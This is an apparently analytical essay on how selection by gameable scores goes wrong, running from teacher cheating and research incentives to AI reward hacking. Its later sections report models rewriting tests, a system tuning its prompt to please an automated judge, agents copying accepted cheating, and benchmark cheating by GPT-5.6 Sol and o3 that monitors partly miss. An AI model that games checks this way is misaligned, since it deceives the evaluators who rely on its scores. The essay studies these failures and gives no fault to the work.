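A teacher who alters answer sheets makes her class's scores jump, but the pupils know no more than before, so they gain little or fall back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and computed

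(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

They also measured how suspicious the answers looked. The signs included blocks of identical answers to consecutive questions, unexpectedly similar answers across the class, similarity concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Any of these patterns can arise by chance, so the estimate relies on how often they occur together. Over most of the range, classes with more suspicious answers were only slightly more likely to have an extreme jump in scores, but such jumps suddenly became much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes and counted the excess above it as cheating.

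Jacob and Levitt estimate that 3.4 to 5.6% of classes a year cheated on at least one of four tests, depending on the cut-offs. For any single test the figure is 1.1 to 2.1%, which is more relevant to a head teacher who uses only one. Even at 2%, if cheats outscore everyone else, there is an 87% chance that the top scorer among 100 applicants is a cheat. The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught fewer than 60% of the cases. But they also found that cheating clusters within schools. If applicants come from the same few schools, more lists will contain no cheats and others will contain several, so this calculation overstates the chance of finding at least one.

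In 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting over 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The next table gives average gains over the previous year, in the test's standard score units, and the retest results.

| Classes | Reading gain | Change at retest | Maths gain | Change at retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
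| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

The retest strongly supports the claim that the method finds cheats, but it gives less support to the assumption that cheats outscore everyone. In maths, the honest classes with large gains did almost as well as the most suspicious classes, even though Jacob and Levitt had picked the suspicious classes partly for their large gains. The second group seems to consist of weak teachers whose cheating raised them to a little above average. An evaluator who hired the top scorer would rarely hire any of them, though she might well prefer them to honest teachers in the middle of the list.

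Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils who missed minimum scores. In classes whose pupils had been one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Jacob and Levitt consider the response large, since the city closed no elementary school on probation during the period and the promotion policy had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

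### When errors have heavy tails

In the example with 5% cheats, expected quality recovers once the list is long enough, because all cheats gain the same 50 points. It may not recover if a few agents gain 50 points, fewer gain 100, and very few gain 500.

Let x = s − q be the total error in the score, from gaming and noise together. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose a teacher of quality 60 needs an error of 40 points to reach a score of 100, and one of quality 50 needs an error of 50. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the better teacher is 110 times as likely to reach that score. If the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², she is only 1.6 times as likely. Under this second assumption, her advantage shrinks to 2% at a score of 1,050, where she needs an error of 990 points instead of 1,000, so quality hardly affects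 who reaches such a score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They are mainly interested in how AI developers train language models, but part of the paper concerns an evaluator who accepts any agent with a score of at least t. If quality and error are independent, errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large errors, then

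E[q | s ≥ t] → E[q] as t → ∞.

In words, the expected quality of the agents she accepts falls back to the average of the whole pool. "Sufficiently heavy" means that errors are subexponential. If x₁ and x₂ are two independent errors, then for very large t

P(x₁ + x₂ > t) ≈ 2P(x₁ > t).

When the sum of two errors is large, it is then almost always because one of them is very large, and the factor of 2 is there because it could be either one. "Sufficiently rarer" means that tᵖ · P(q > t)/P(x > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

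The proof covers each level of quality that could produce an extreme score. Very bad agents are rare and would need even larger errors than the others. Ordinary agents all have nearly the same chance of a large enough error, so selecting for an extreme score hardly changes their mix of quality. An agent could also combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error, but that is less likely than a single enormous error. An agent could reach the score on quality alone, but by assumption quality that high is much rarer than errors that large. Nearly all agents with extreme scores are therefore ordinary ones, and they are no better than average.

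When errors have light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit as the evaluator raises her threshold. Light tails here means that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix to an earlier forum post on the same result, adds that if quality and error are independent, selecting for high scores never yields worse agents than a random draw. Together with the theorem, this implies that under heavy tails a moderate threshold improves quality, but a very high one loses the improvement. The word "catastrophic" may therefore mislead, because the evaluator ends up where she would have been without a test, which is bad mainly if she paid for the test or counted on the result.

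A school test has a maximum score, so its errors can't have a heavy tail. The theorem still describes what to expect over the range where the errors look heavy-tailed.

### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails don't protect an evaluator without it. Suppose a test measures teachers exactly if their quality is more than 10 points from the average, but measures all other teachers with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 20. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary teachers with lucky classes. Kwa and colleagues use this example, in other units, and state that expected quality falls back to the average. That is slightly too pessimistic. Expected quality approaches 65 rather than the average of 55, because the best of the ordinary teachers are still more likely than the rest of them to get very high scores. But their main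 point holds, since no threshold, however high, will find the exceptional teachers.

If the worst agents have the largest errors, picking the top scorer can be worse than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but are enormous, in both directions, for very bad agents. The worst agents therefore get the highest scores, even though the test is unbiased.

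Kwa and colleagues also examined the errors of two real but fairly small reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by another language model, but its results on random text were ambiguous. The smaller model's rewards on random text also looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for inputs with extreme rewards and found none large enough to suggest a heavy tail. They treat these results as evidence that the errors have light tails, though they could observe only the rewards, not the errors.

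If the errors were also independent of true quality, selecting harder for reward should keep improving the answers. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that it eventually makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because whatever earns an answer undeserved reward may also make it bad. They can't rule out that other reward models have heavier tails.

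### Choosing at random from the top

If the highest scores are suspect, an evaluator can choose at random from, say, the top fifth. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule, called quantilization, for AI systems that choose among actions. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't mention market crashes, the most profitable strategy may cause one.

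Let f be the fraction from which the evaluator draws. With n applicants, a blind draw picks each with probability 1/n. A draw from the top fraction picks each of them with probability 1/(fn), and nobody else. No applicant's chance therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/f, which gives a bound on harm:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of a blind draw) / f.

The bound holds for any harm the score misses, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what the harm is, only that the pool as a whole is safe enough. When 5% of applicants cheat, a random draw from the top fifth picks a cheat at most 25% of the time, whereas the top scorer among 100 is a cheat 99% of the time. A teacher drawn from the top fifth has an expected quality of about 66. That is 11 points better than hiring a top scorer if all the cheats tie at the maximum score. If they don't tie, it is no better on average, but the evaluator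 is still much less likely to hire a cheat.

The rule wastes information when errors are normal. In the example with noise and no gaming, the top scorer among 100 has an expected quality of 73, compared with 65 for a random member of the top fifth. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems that learn from demonstrations, with the demonstrations serving as the pool. The rule gives better guarantees than its alternatives if the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates performance. If the score underestimates performance, the system should either imitate the demonstrations or optimise the score fully.

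The bound also assumes the pool is fixed, which is reasonable for an AI system's possible actions but less so for teachers, who can respond to the hiring rule. More of them may cheat once they know that the head teacher hires from the top fifth. If the share of cheats rises from 5% to 20%, they fill the top fifth, and the head teacher hires a cheat every time. In the worst case, all teachers inflate their scores as much as they can, and a draw from the pool is no longer a safe baseline. The rule therefore needs something else to limit gaming, such as teachers caring about their pupils as well as their scores.

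### Gambling for the top place

Agents can also game a contest by taking risks, without raising their average score. A teacher might spend the year on the three topics she thinks will be on the test. If she guesses right, her class does very well, and if not, it does badly.

Suppose a teacher needs a score of 80 to come top. A strong teacher of quality 70, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, reaches 80 16% of the time. A weak teacher of quality 50 with the same standard deviation reaches it 0.13% of the time. If the weak teacher gambles and triples her standard deviation, her chance also rises to 16%. The strong teacher can restore her lead by gambling too, which raises her chance to 37%. But she is then only 2.3 times as likely to reach 80 as the weak teacher, compared with over 100 times when neither gambled.

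If a score of 60 were enough, the strong teacher's best choice would be to play safe, and she would succeed 84% of the time. The weak teacher could raise her chance from 16% to 37% by gambling. The strong teacher would then be 2.3 times as likely to succeed as the weak one, down from 5.3 times, so gambling does less damage to the ranking when the required score is lower.

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) studies contests in which agents can choose any pattern of risk as long as their average score stays the same and no score is below zero. Suppose Adams averages 60 and Brown averages 50. If Adams scored exactly 60 every time, Brown could beat her 82% of the time by gambling on 61 or zero, so she has to gamble too. In equilibrium, Adams spreads her score evenly between 0 and 120, while Brown does the same five times out of six and otherwise scores zero. Adams then wins 58% of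 the time, though she would always win if neither gambled. Few real agents have this much control over their risks, so the 58% figure is an extreme case.

Contestants gamble more when they have more rivals. In the main model of Fang and colleagues, all contestants are equally able, so there is no best one to select, but the model still shows how scores change with the number of rivals. When two contestants compete for one prize, scores spread evenly from zero to twice the average. With ten contestants, scores range up to ten times the average, but half are below 2% of the average. In a laboratory experiment, participants built score distributions on a screen. When more rivals competed for the same number of prizes, participants chose more spread-out distributions with a longer upper tail, as the model predicts.

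An evaluator may therefore select better by making the competition less intense. Fang and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Fang and Noe in which "soft" rank-based promotion policies can increase the correlation between ability and selection by reducing the effects of risk-taking.

She might also distrust very high scores. In *Noisy Agents* (Espinosa and Ray, 2018), an evaluator decides whether to keep a single agent, who is either good or bad and knows which. The agent can't change the average score but can, at a cost, make the score more or less noisy. Espinosa and Ray prove that keeping the agent whenever the score is above some threshold is almost never an equilibrium. It would require good and bad agents to choose exactly the same amount of noise, which they would do only by coincidence.

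In the equilibrium Espinosa and Ray consider most plausible, bad agents add more noise, and the evaluator keeps only agents with moderate scores. Suppose good and bad agents are equally common. Good agents' scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and bad agents' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A score between 48 and 78 is then more likely to come from a good agent, but a score of 90 is six times as likely to come from a bad agent as from a good one. There can also be an opposite equilibrium, in which good agents take the larger risks and the evaluator keeps agents with extreme scores, but Espinosa and Ray find conditions that rule it out.

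Their survey of earlier work describes a related finding by Hvide about motivation. If two agents compete to produce the highest output and can freely add noise, they take large risks and make little effort. A prize for coming closest to a fixed target can instead lead to high effort and little risk.

Both remedies depend on agents being unable to lower a score once they have it. Espinosa and Ray assume this explicitly, and the assumption is reasonable for a fund manager whose client can see every return. It is less reasonable for a teacher who changes wrong answers on students' answer sheets, because the teacher could easily stop at a score of 75.

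## How agents with no wish to game come to game

The contestants who gambled and the teachers who altered answer sheets did so to get ahead. But an agent can also inflate her score reluctantly, because her rivals inflate theirs, or without knowing it.

### Three reasons for gaming

In the opening example, the head teacher keeps Brown, the worse of the two teachers, because coaching raises Brown's score by 35 points and Adams's by only 20. The scores don't show why Brown gained more. She may value a high score for itself, because she is proud of it or enjoys beating the test. She may not care about the score but need the job that depends on it. Or she may have no wish to game the test, and drill her classes on old questions because the teachers who trained her did and she believes it is good teaching.

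The ranking is equally wrong in all three cases, but they differ in what happens when the stakes fall. If Brown games only for the job, and gains more because she is better at gaming, lower stakes shrink her advantage until Adams wins, as in the linear model. Suppose instead that the two are equally good at gaming (mγ = 50 in that model), but that pride makes every point worth an extra 0.3 to Brown. At stakes of w, the scores are then

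Adams: 60 + 50w

Brown: 50 + 50(w + 0.3) = 65 + 50w

and Brown wins by five points at any stakes, even if nothing depends on the result. If Brown drills out of habit, lower stakes make the error larger. Her gain stays at 35, while Adams, who coaches only for the job, gains less and less. At w = 0, Brown wins by 85 to 60.

Manheim and Garrabrant make similar distinctions. Within the adversarial type of Goodhart's law, they separate agents who already had their own goals from agents whose goals the evaluator changed by offering a reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a perhaps untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes for the money. Selecting on a score is enough to produce the regressional and extremal types, even without an agent that has goals.

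### When both candidates would rather not coach

Suppose Adams and Brown care only about the permanent post, which is worth 100 to each of them. Coaching adds 20 points to a score and lowers the teacher's payoff by 10. Noise has a standard deviation of 10, as before. Adams then wins 76% of the time if both coach or neither does, 98% of the time if only she coaches, and 24% of the time if only Brown does. The next table gives the average payoffs, with Adams's first.

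| | Brown doesn't coach | Brown coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Adams doesn't coach | 76, 24 | 24, 66 |
| Adams coaches | 88, 2 | 66, 14 |

If Brown doesn't coach, Adams gets 88 by coaching and 76 by not coaching. If Brown does, Adams gets 66 by coaching and 24 by not coaching. Coaching is better for her either way. It is also better for Brown, who gets 66 instead of 24 if Adams doesn't coach, and 14 instead of 2 if she does. So both coach and end up with 66 and 14, though both would prefer the 76 and 24 they would get if neither did. This is the same trap as in signal jamming. Even if they dislike coaching, each does better by coaching, whatever the other does, as long as its total downside, including a bad conscience, is below about 22.

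The head teacher picks the better candidate 76% of the time whether both coach or neither does. Suppose Adams thinks coaching is wrong and would do it only for a gain of more than 60. Then only Brown coaches, and the head teacher picks the better candidate just 24% of the time. If instead only Brown has scruples, the head teacher picks the better candidate 98% of the time. A ranking can therefore be less accurate when one agent refuses to game than when all of them do.

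### How a habit spreads without a motive

Gaming can also spread among agents who never consider whether it is worthwhile. Suppose some habits raise a score without raising quality, evaluators keep high-scoring agents or newcomers copy them, and agents stick to their habits and pass them on. Then the habits that inflate scores become more common, even if nobody wants to game and evaluators would dismiss any gamer they could recognise.

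Suppose that in each round an agent with such a habit is k times as likely to stay as an honest one, and that newcomers learn their habits from those who stayed. The odds of meeting a gamer then grow by a factor of k each round:

odds after t rounds = (odds at the start) × kᵗ.

If 1% of agents game at first, the odds that an agent games are 1 to 99. With k = 2, these odds double each round, so after seven rounds they are 128 to 99, and about 56% of agents game.

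A k of 2, meaning that gamers are kept at twice the rate of honest agents, isn't extreme. Suppose gaming raises a score by two standard deviations of quality, scores have no noise, and the evaluator replaces the lower-scoring half of her agents. While gamers are rare, she keeps 98% of them and about half of the honest agents, so k is about 2. Once half of the agents game, she keeps 84% of the gamers and 16% of the honest agents, which raises k above 5.

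Whether agents keep gaming matters as much as whether they are selected. If half of the gamers stopped each round, a k of 2 would only make up for the loss, and the share of gamers would stay close to 1%.

### Why mixed populations are hardest to compare

As the habit spreads, the score first becomes less informative and then recovers. Let p be the share of agents who game, and let each gain d standard deviations of quality. Assume that the habit is unrelated to quality and that there is no noise. An agent gains either dσ_q or nothing, so the variance of gaming gains is d²p(1 − p)σ_q², and

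R² = 1 / (1 + d²p(1 − p)).

The score is least informative when half of the agents game, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. With d = 2, R squared is 0.96 when 1% of agents game, 0.50 when half do, and 0.96 when 99% do.

The next table follows a population that starts with 1% gamers, with k = 2. Its last column counts pairs directly, as in the earlier example of a few heavy cheats. The score correctly ranks every pair of agents of the same kind, but only 58% of pairs with one gamer and one honest agent.

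| Rounds | Share who game | R squared | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.96 | 99% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.68 | 90% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.50 | 79% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.76 | 93% |
| 14 | 99% | 0.98 | 99% |

Selection also improves average quality least midway through this process. Keeping the better-scoring half of the agents raises average quality by 0.80 standard deviations if none or all of them game, but by only 0.48 if half do.

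The recovery depends on gaming leaving quality unchanged. If drilling replaces teaching, the ranking may become accurate again after every teacher has become worse, or it may stay inaccurate. Suppose the standard deviation of noise is half that of quality, which gives a score without gaming an R squared of 0.8. If gaming replaces so much real work that the standard deviation of quality falls to a tenth of what it was, R squared drops to 0.04, even though everyone games equally.

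### Laboratories that never cheat

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a case of this kind, in which the agents are research laboratories and the score is essentially the number of papers a laboratory publishes. No laboratory in the model cheats or responds to incentives. Each passes its habits on to the new laboratories it gives rise to.

One in ten of the hypotheses that laboratories test is true. A laboratory recognises a true hypothesis with probability W, called its power, and mistakes a false one for true with probability

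α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

where e is the effort it puts into rigorous methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort reduces false positives but slows the work down. In each period a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The next table shows the consequences for laboratories that have a power of 0.8 and test only new hypotheses.

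| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings per 100 periods | False findings per 100 periods | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, but they are lost among 21 times as many false ones.

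In the simulation, 100 laboratories started with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. In each period, the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories closed, and the most successful of ten randomly drawn laboratories founded a new one that copied its methods. The new laboratory's effort differed from its parent's by a small random amount one time in a hundred. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million periods each time. Effort fell to very low levels, and most published findings came to be false. When they fixed effort and let power vary, laboratories evolved to declare every hypothesis true, which Smaldino and McElreath admit no real research group could get away with.

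Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories replicate each other's results, and a failed replication took away 100 times the payoff the original laboratory had gained from the finding. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version without evolution, replication could make careful laboratories more successful on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals of all. Since the most successful of ten laboratories founds the next one, the highest totals matter more than the averages, as they do when a head teacher hires the top scorer from a long list.

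While effort is falling, a higher publication count indicates a less careful laboratory. Once all laboratories are equally careless, the counts differ mainly because some laboratories are older or luckier, so a higher count still doesn't indicate a better laboratory.

### The evidence from statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence that something similar has happened in real science by examining statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Small studies are cheap to run but have little power. Methodologists have urged researchers to increase power since 1962. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011 and found that the average power to detect small effects was 0.24. Time explained about 0.1% of the variation in power, so there was no sign of improvement.

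These figures show that half a century of advice had little effect, but they don't show that selection was the reason. Effort falls in the model, which would suggest that research gets worse, but measured power stayed flat. Deliberate choice could also explain low power. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* summarises a model by Higginson and Munafò in which research groups that maximise their own success run small studies with a power of only 10 to 40%. Smaldino and McElreath think that selection and deliberate choice probably both play a part, but concede that the available evidence can't settle the matter.

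They also compare good research to a public good, because it benefits everyone but burdens the researchers who take care. Adams and Brown would both gain from an agreement not to coach, if each could check that the other kept it. Careful laboratories may not gain from a similar agreement, because their reward is better knowledge, but hiring committees in the model count papers.

### Later tests of the model

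In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report on a new version of the program, which Kohrt wrote from the published description before looking at the original code. The new version reproduced four of the five figures of simulation results. The fifth, in which laboratories could also evolve how often they replicated others' work, differed because of a coding error in the original. With the error corrected, laboratories switched almost entirely to replication after about 730,000 periods, because careless replications were easy to publish. They switched back as falling effort made new findings even easier to produce. The false-positive rate still rose to 0.67, the highest value the formula allows at that power. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledge the error and maintain their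 conclusions.

A successful replication of the model shows only that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a follow-up to the model, revisits the assumption that negative results go unpublished. More journals now accept them, and some agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results. If negative results counted as much as positive ones, a laboratory with an effort of 1 would publish only 1.6 times as much as one with an effort of 75, instead of nearly nine times as much. Selection would still favour carelessness, but much less strongly.

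Stewart and Plotkin raise a more basic objection in *The natural selection of good science* (2020). In the original model, laboratories cannot improve the hypotheses they test. Stewart and Plotkin let them spend effort on theory, so that more of their hypotheses are true. Good science can then be stable despite the pressure to publish, with false positives close to the lowest rate that is technically possible. The effort is essential, because bad science could still take over when laboratories got equally strong hypotheses without it. Even with the effort, a field can end up with bad science, depending on where it starts, but over a broad range of assumptions most starting points lead to good science. Selection for a gameable score therefore doesn't have to ruin quality if better work can also raise the score.

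### Choosing the best of many answers

Some cases in machine learning make it especially clear that gaming needs no motive. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n answers to a question from a language model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The answers take the place of the agents, and the language model doesn't change. Suppose one answer in a hundred happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model and outscores all ordinary answers. As with cheats in a long list of applicants, the chance of picking one rises with n, from 1% when n is 1 to 47% when n is 64 and 92% when n is 256. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate an evaluator's errors, even if the optimiser has no representation of the flaw.

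Wahi also describes a production system that revised its own prompt to get more approvals from an automated judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, which raised the share of approved explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

Best-of-n applies a limited amount of selection. A standard measure of how far it moves the answers from the model's usual ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is at most

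log n − (n − 1)/n.

With 64 answers, best-of-n reaches a divergence of about 3.2. OpenAI reports that, in early work on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach that divergence.

More selection doesn't always do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality may change as n grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Quality can also turn more than once, so the paper's theorem, which allows at most one turning point, doesn't hold in general. Suppose that answers are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring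 of n answers, is then right 49% of the time with one answer, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and almost always with 100,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more accurate version. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and Q(u) the average true quality of answers at that position. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is

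V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weights n · uⁿ⁻¹ shift towards the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues show that V can have no more turning points than Q, so selecting from more answers can do harm only if higher-scoring answers are worse somewhere in the ranking.

They looked for such failures in public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing computer programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked with two answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others it fell from the start, by up to 17 points. Such failures seem to be uncommon with 32 answers, but the data don't show what happens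 with thousands. Pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a reward model ranks pairs of answers, predicted the failures about as well as a measure designed for the top of the ranking, so it was still a useful warning sign.

### Training on whatever scored well

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged from one question to the next. Training makes the effect of selection last, because the model becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced this process in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer as a short program alongside a test file, and it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they knew the true quality of every answer.

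The researchers asked a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the solutions they had kept, and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using passing the test as the main reward.

Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Several of the other six learned to cheat when they imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning. They cheated very little at first, but two of them ended up cheating in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation, while their ability to solve the puzzle honestly declined. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat. The form of the cheating suggests that the models picked it up from the solutions they imitated. One of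 the two that cheated most almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

All three premises of the selection argument held here. Cheating raised the score, the filter kept high scorers, and the habit survived into the next stage of training. The proviso about quality failed, as it did for the laboratories, because once nearly every answer passes by cheating, a pass no longer shows whether a model can do arithmetic. The experiment used small models and a single artificial puzzle, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

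Habits can also persist without any training if a model remembers what it did earlier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play ten word-guessing games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had used it once was almost certain to use it again. Two of the five models tested never used it. The pattern may reflect knowledge as much as habit, since a model that has found the solution once knows where to look.

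Copying between agents has effects like those of training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Coding agents seldom cheated when they worked alone, but after a team saw one instance of cheating accepted, cheating spread among its agents, even though every agent's instructions forbade it. The agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying, so this was not blind selection. A single sentence explaining how acceptance worked made some agents cheat even without an example to copy. The agents are therefore more like Adams and Brown in the payoff table, who coach because of what the evaluator rewards, than like the laboratories, which never respond to incentives.

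## What happens to rankings of AI models when benchmarks are gamed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Researchers can test models in ways that are rarely possible with teachers or surgeons. They can run the same model many times, score the same runs under different rules, or train the model further and test it again. They can then measure how much gaming changes the scores, and sometimes how much it changes the ranking.

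### One model, three results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, and got three very different results from the same runs. The 50% time horizon is how long a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

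Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how METR scores the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
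| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The choice of rule can change how models rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of over 270 hours would seem to put it far ahead of both. Comparisons with much weaker models are more reliable. A model with a one-hour horizon ranks below Sol under all three rules, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours.

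An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours. On 8-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 60% of runs, cheats successfully in 10% and fails in 30%. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40%, cheats successfully in 30% and fails in 30%.

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 60% on 8-hour tasks to 40% on 16-hour tasks. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is then 11.3 hours, half a doubling above 8. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, the success rates become 67% and 57%, and extending that trend gives a horizon of about 27 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% at both lengths, so the data can't be used to estimate where it would fall to 50%.

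METR had a similar problem with its longest tasks. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative ones, which is why that interval is so wide.

### Bounds on honest performance

Let p be the share of runs in which a model succeeds honestly and c the share in which it cheats. If it had been unable to cheat, its success rate would have been between p, which counts every cheating run as a failure, and p + c, which counts every one as a success. Discarding the cheating runs gives p/(1 − c), which is correct only if the model would have succeeded honestly as often in those runs as it did in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, this estimate is too high.

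An evaluator can therefore be sure that model A is better at the tasks than model B only if

p_A > p_B + c_B.

Suppose model A succeeds in 60% of runs and never cheats, while model B succeeds honestly in 50% and cheats in 30%. If B couldn't cheat, it might succeed in anywhere from 50% to 80% of runs, so no scoring rule can show which model is better. The evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run B again. If B had cheated in only 5% of runs, A would be ahead under every scoring rule.

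The best rule also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, because cheating doesn't produce working software. Someone checking whether a model could do something dangerous needs to know the model's full ability, which counting cheating as failure may greatly underestimate.

METR's question was of the second kind. It wanted to know, among other things, whether Sol could fully automate AI research. METR couldn't answer this from the time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. This is plausible, but it rests partly on scores from the developer, which also had a right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did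 not change its conclusions.

### How often models cheat

How often a model cheats can vary widely between tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mainly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

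METR's main explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. But visible scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and METR ran the model with different supporting software.

If a score is the percentage of tasks passed, cheating in 0.7% of runs can raise it by at most 0.7 points, which would rarely change a ranking, while cheating in 30% of runs can raise it by up to 30 points. A model that cheats heavily on one benchmark may still have a trustworthy score on another where it rarely cheats.

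METR removes the successful cheating it finds before it reports scores, so only the cases it misses can distort its rankings. To see how many it might miss, METR searched one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways. It found three cases of cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and four by having an AI monitor read the transcripts. Both methods found two of the same cases, so the total was five.

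The first method found two of the monitor's four cases. If it also finds half of all cases, its three cases imply a total of about six, which would mean METR missed one. This estimate is rough, because the numbers are tiny and a well-hidden case may escape both methods. METR warns that it may have found far fewer cases than there were. Some missed cases don't affect the ranking, because the cheating failed to raise the score.

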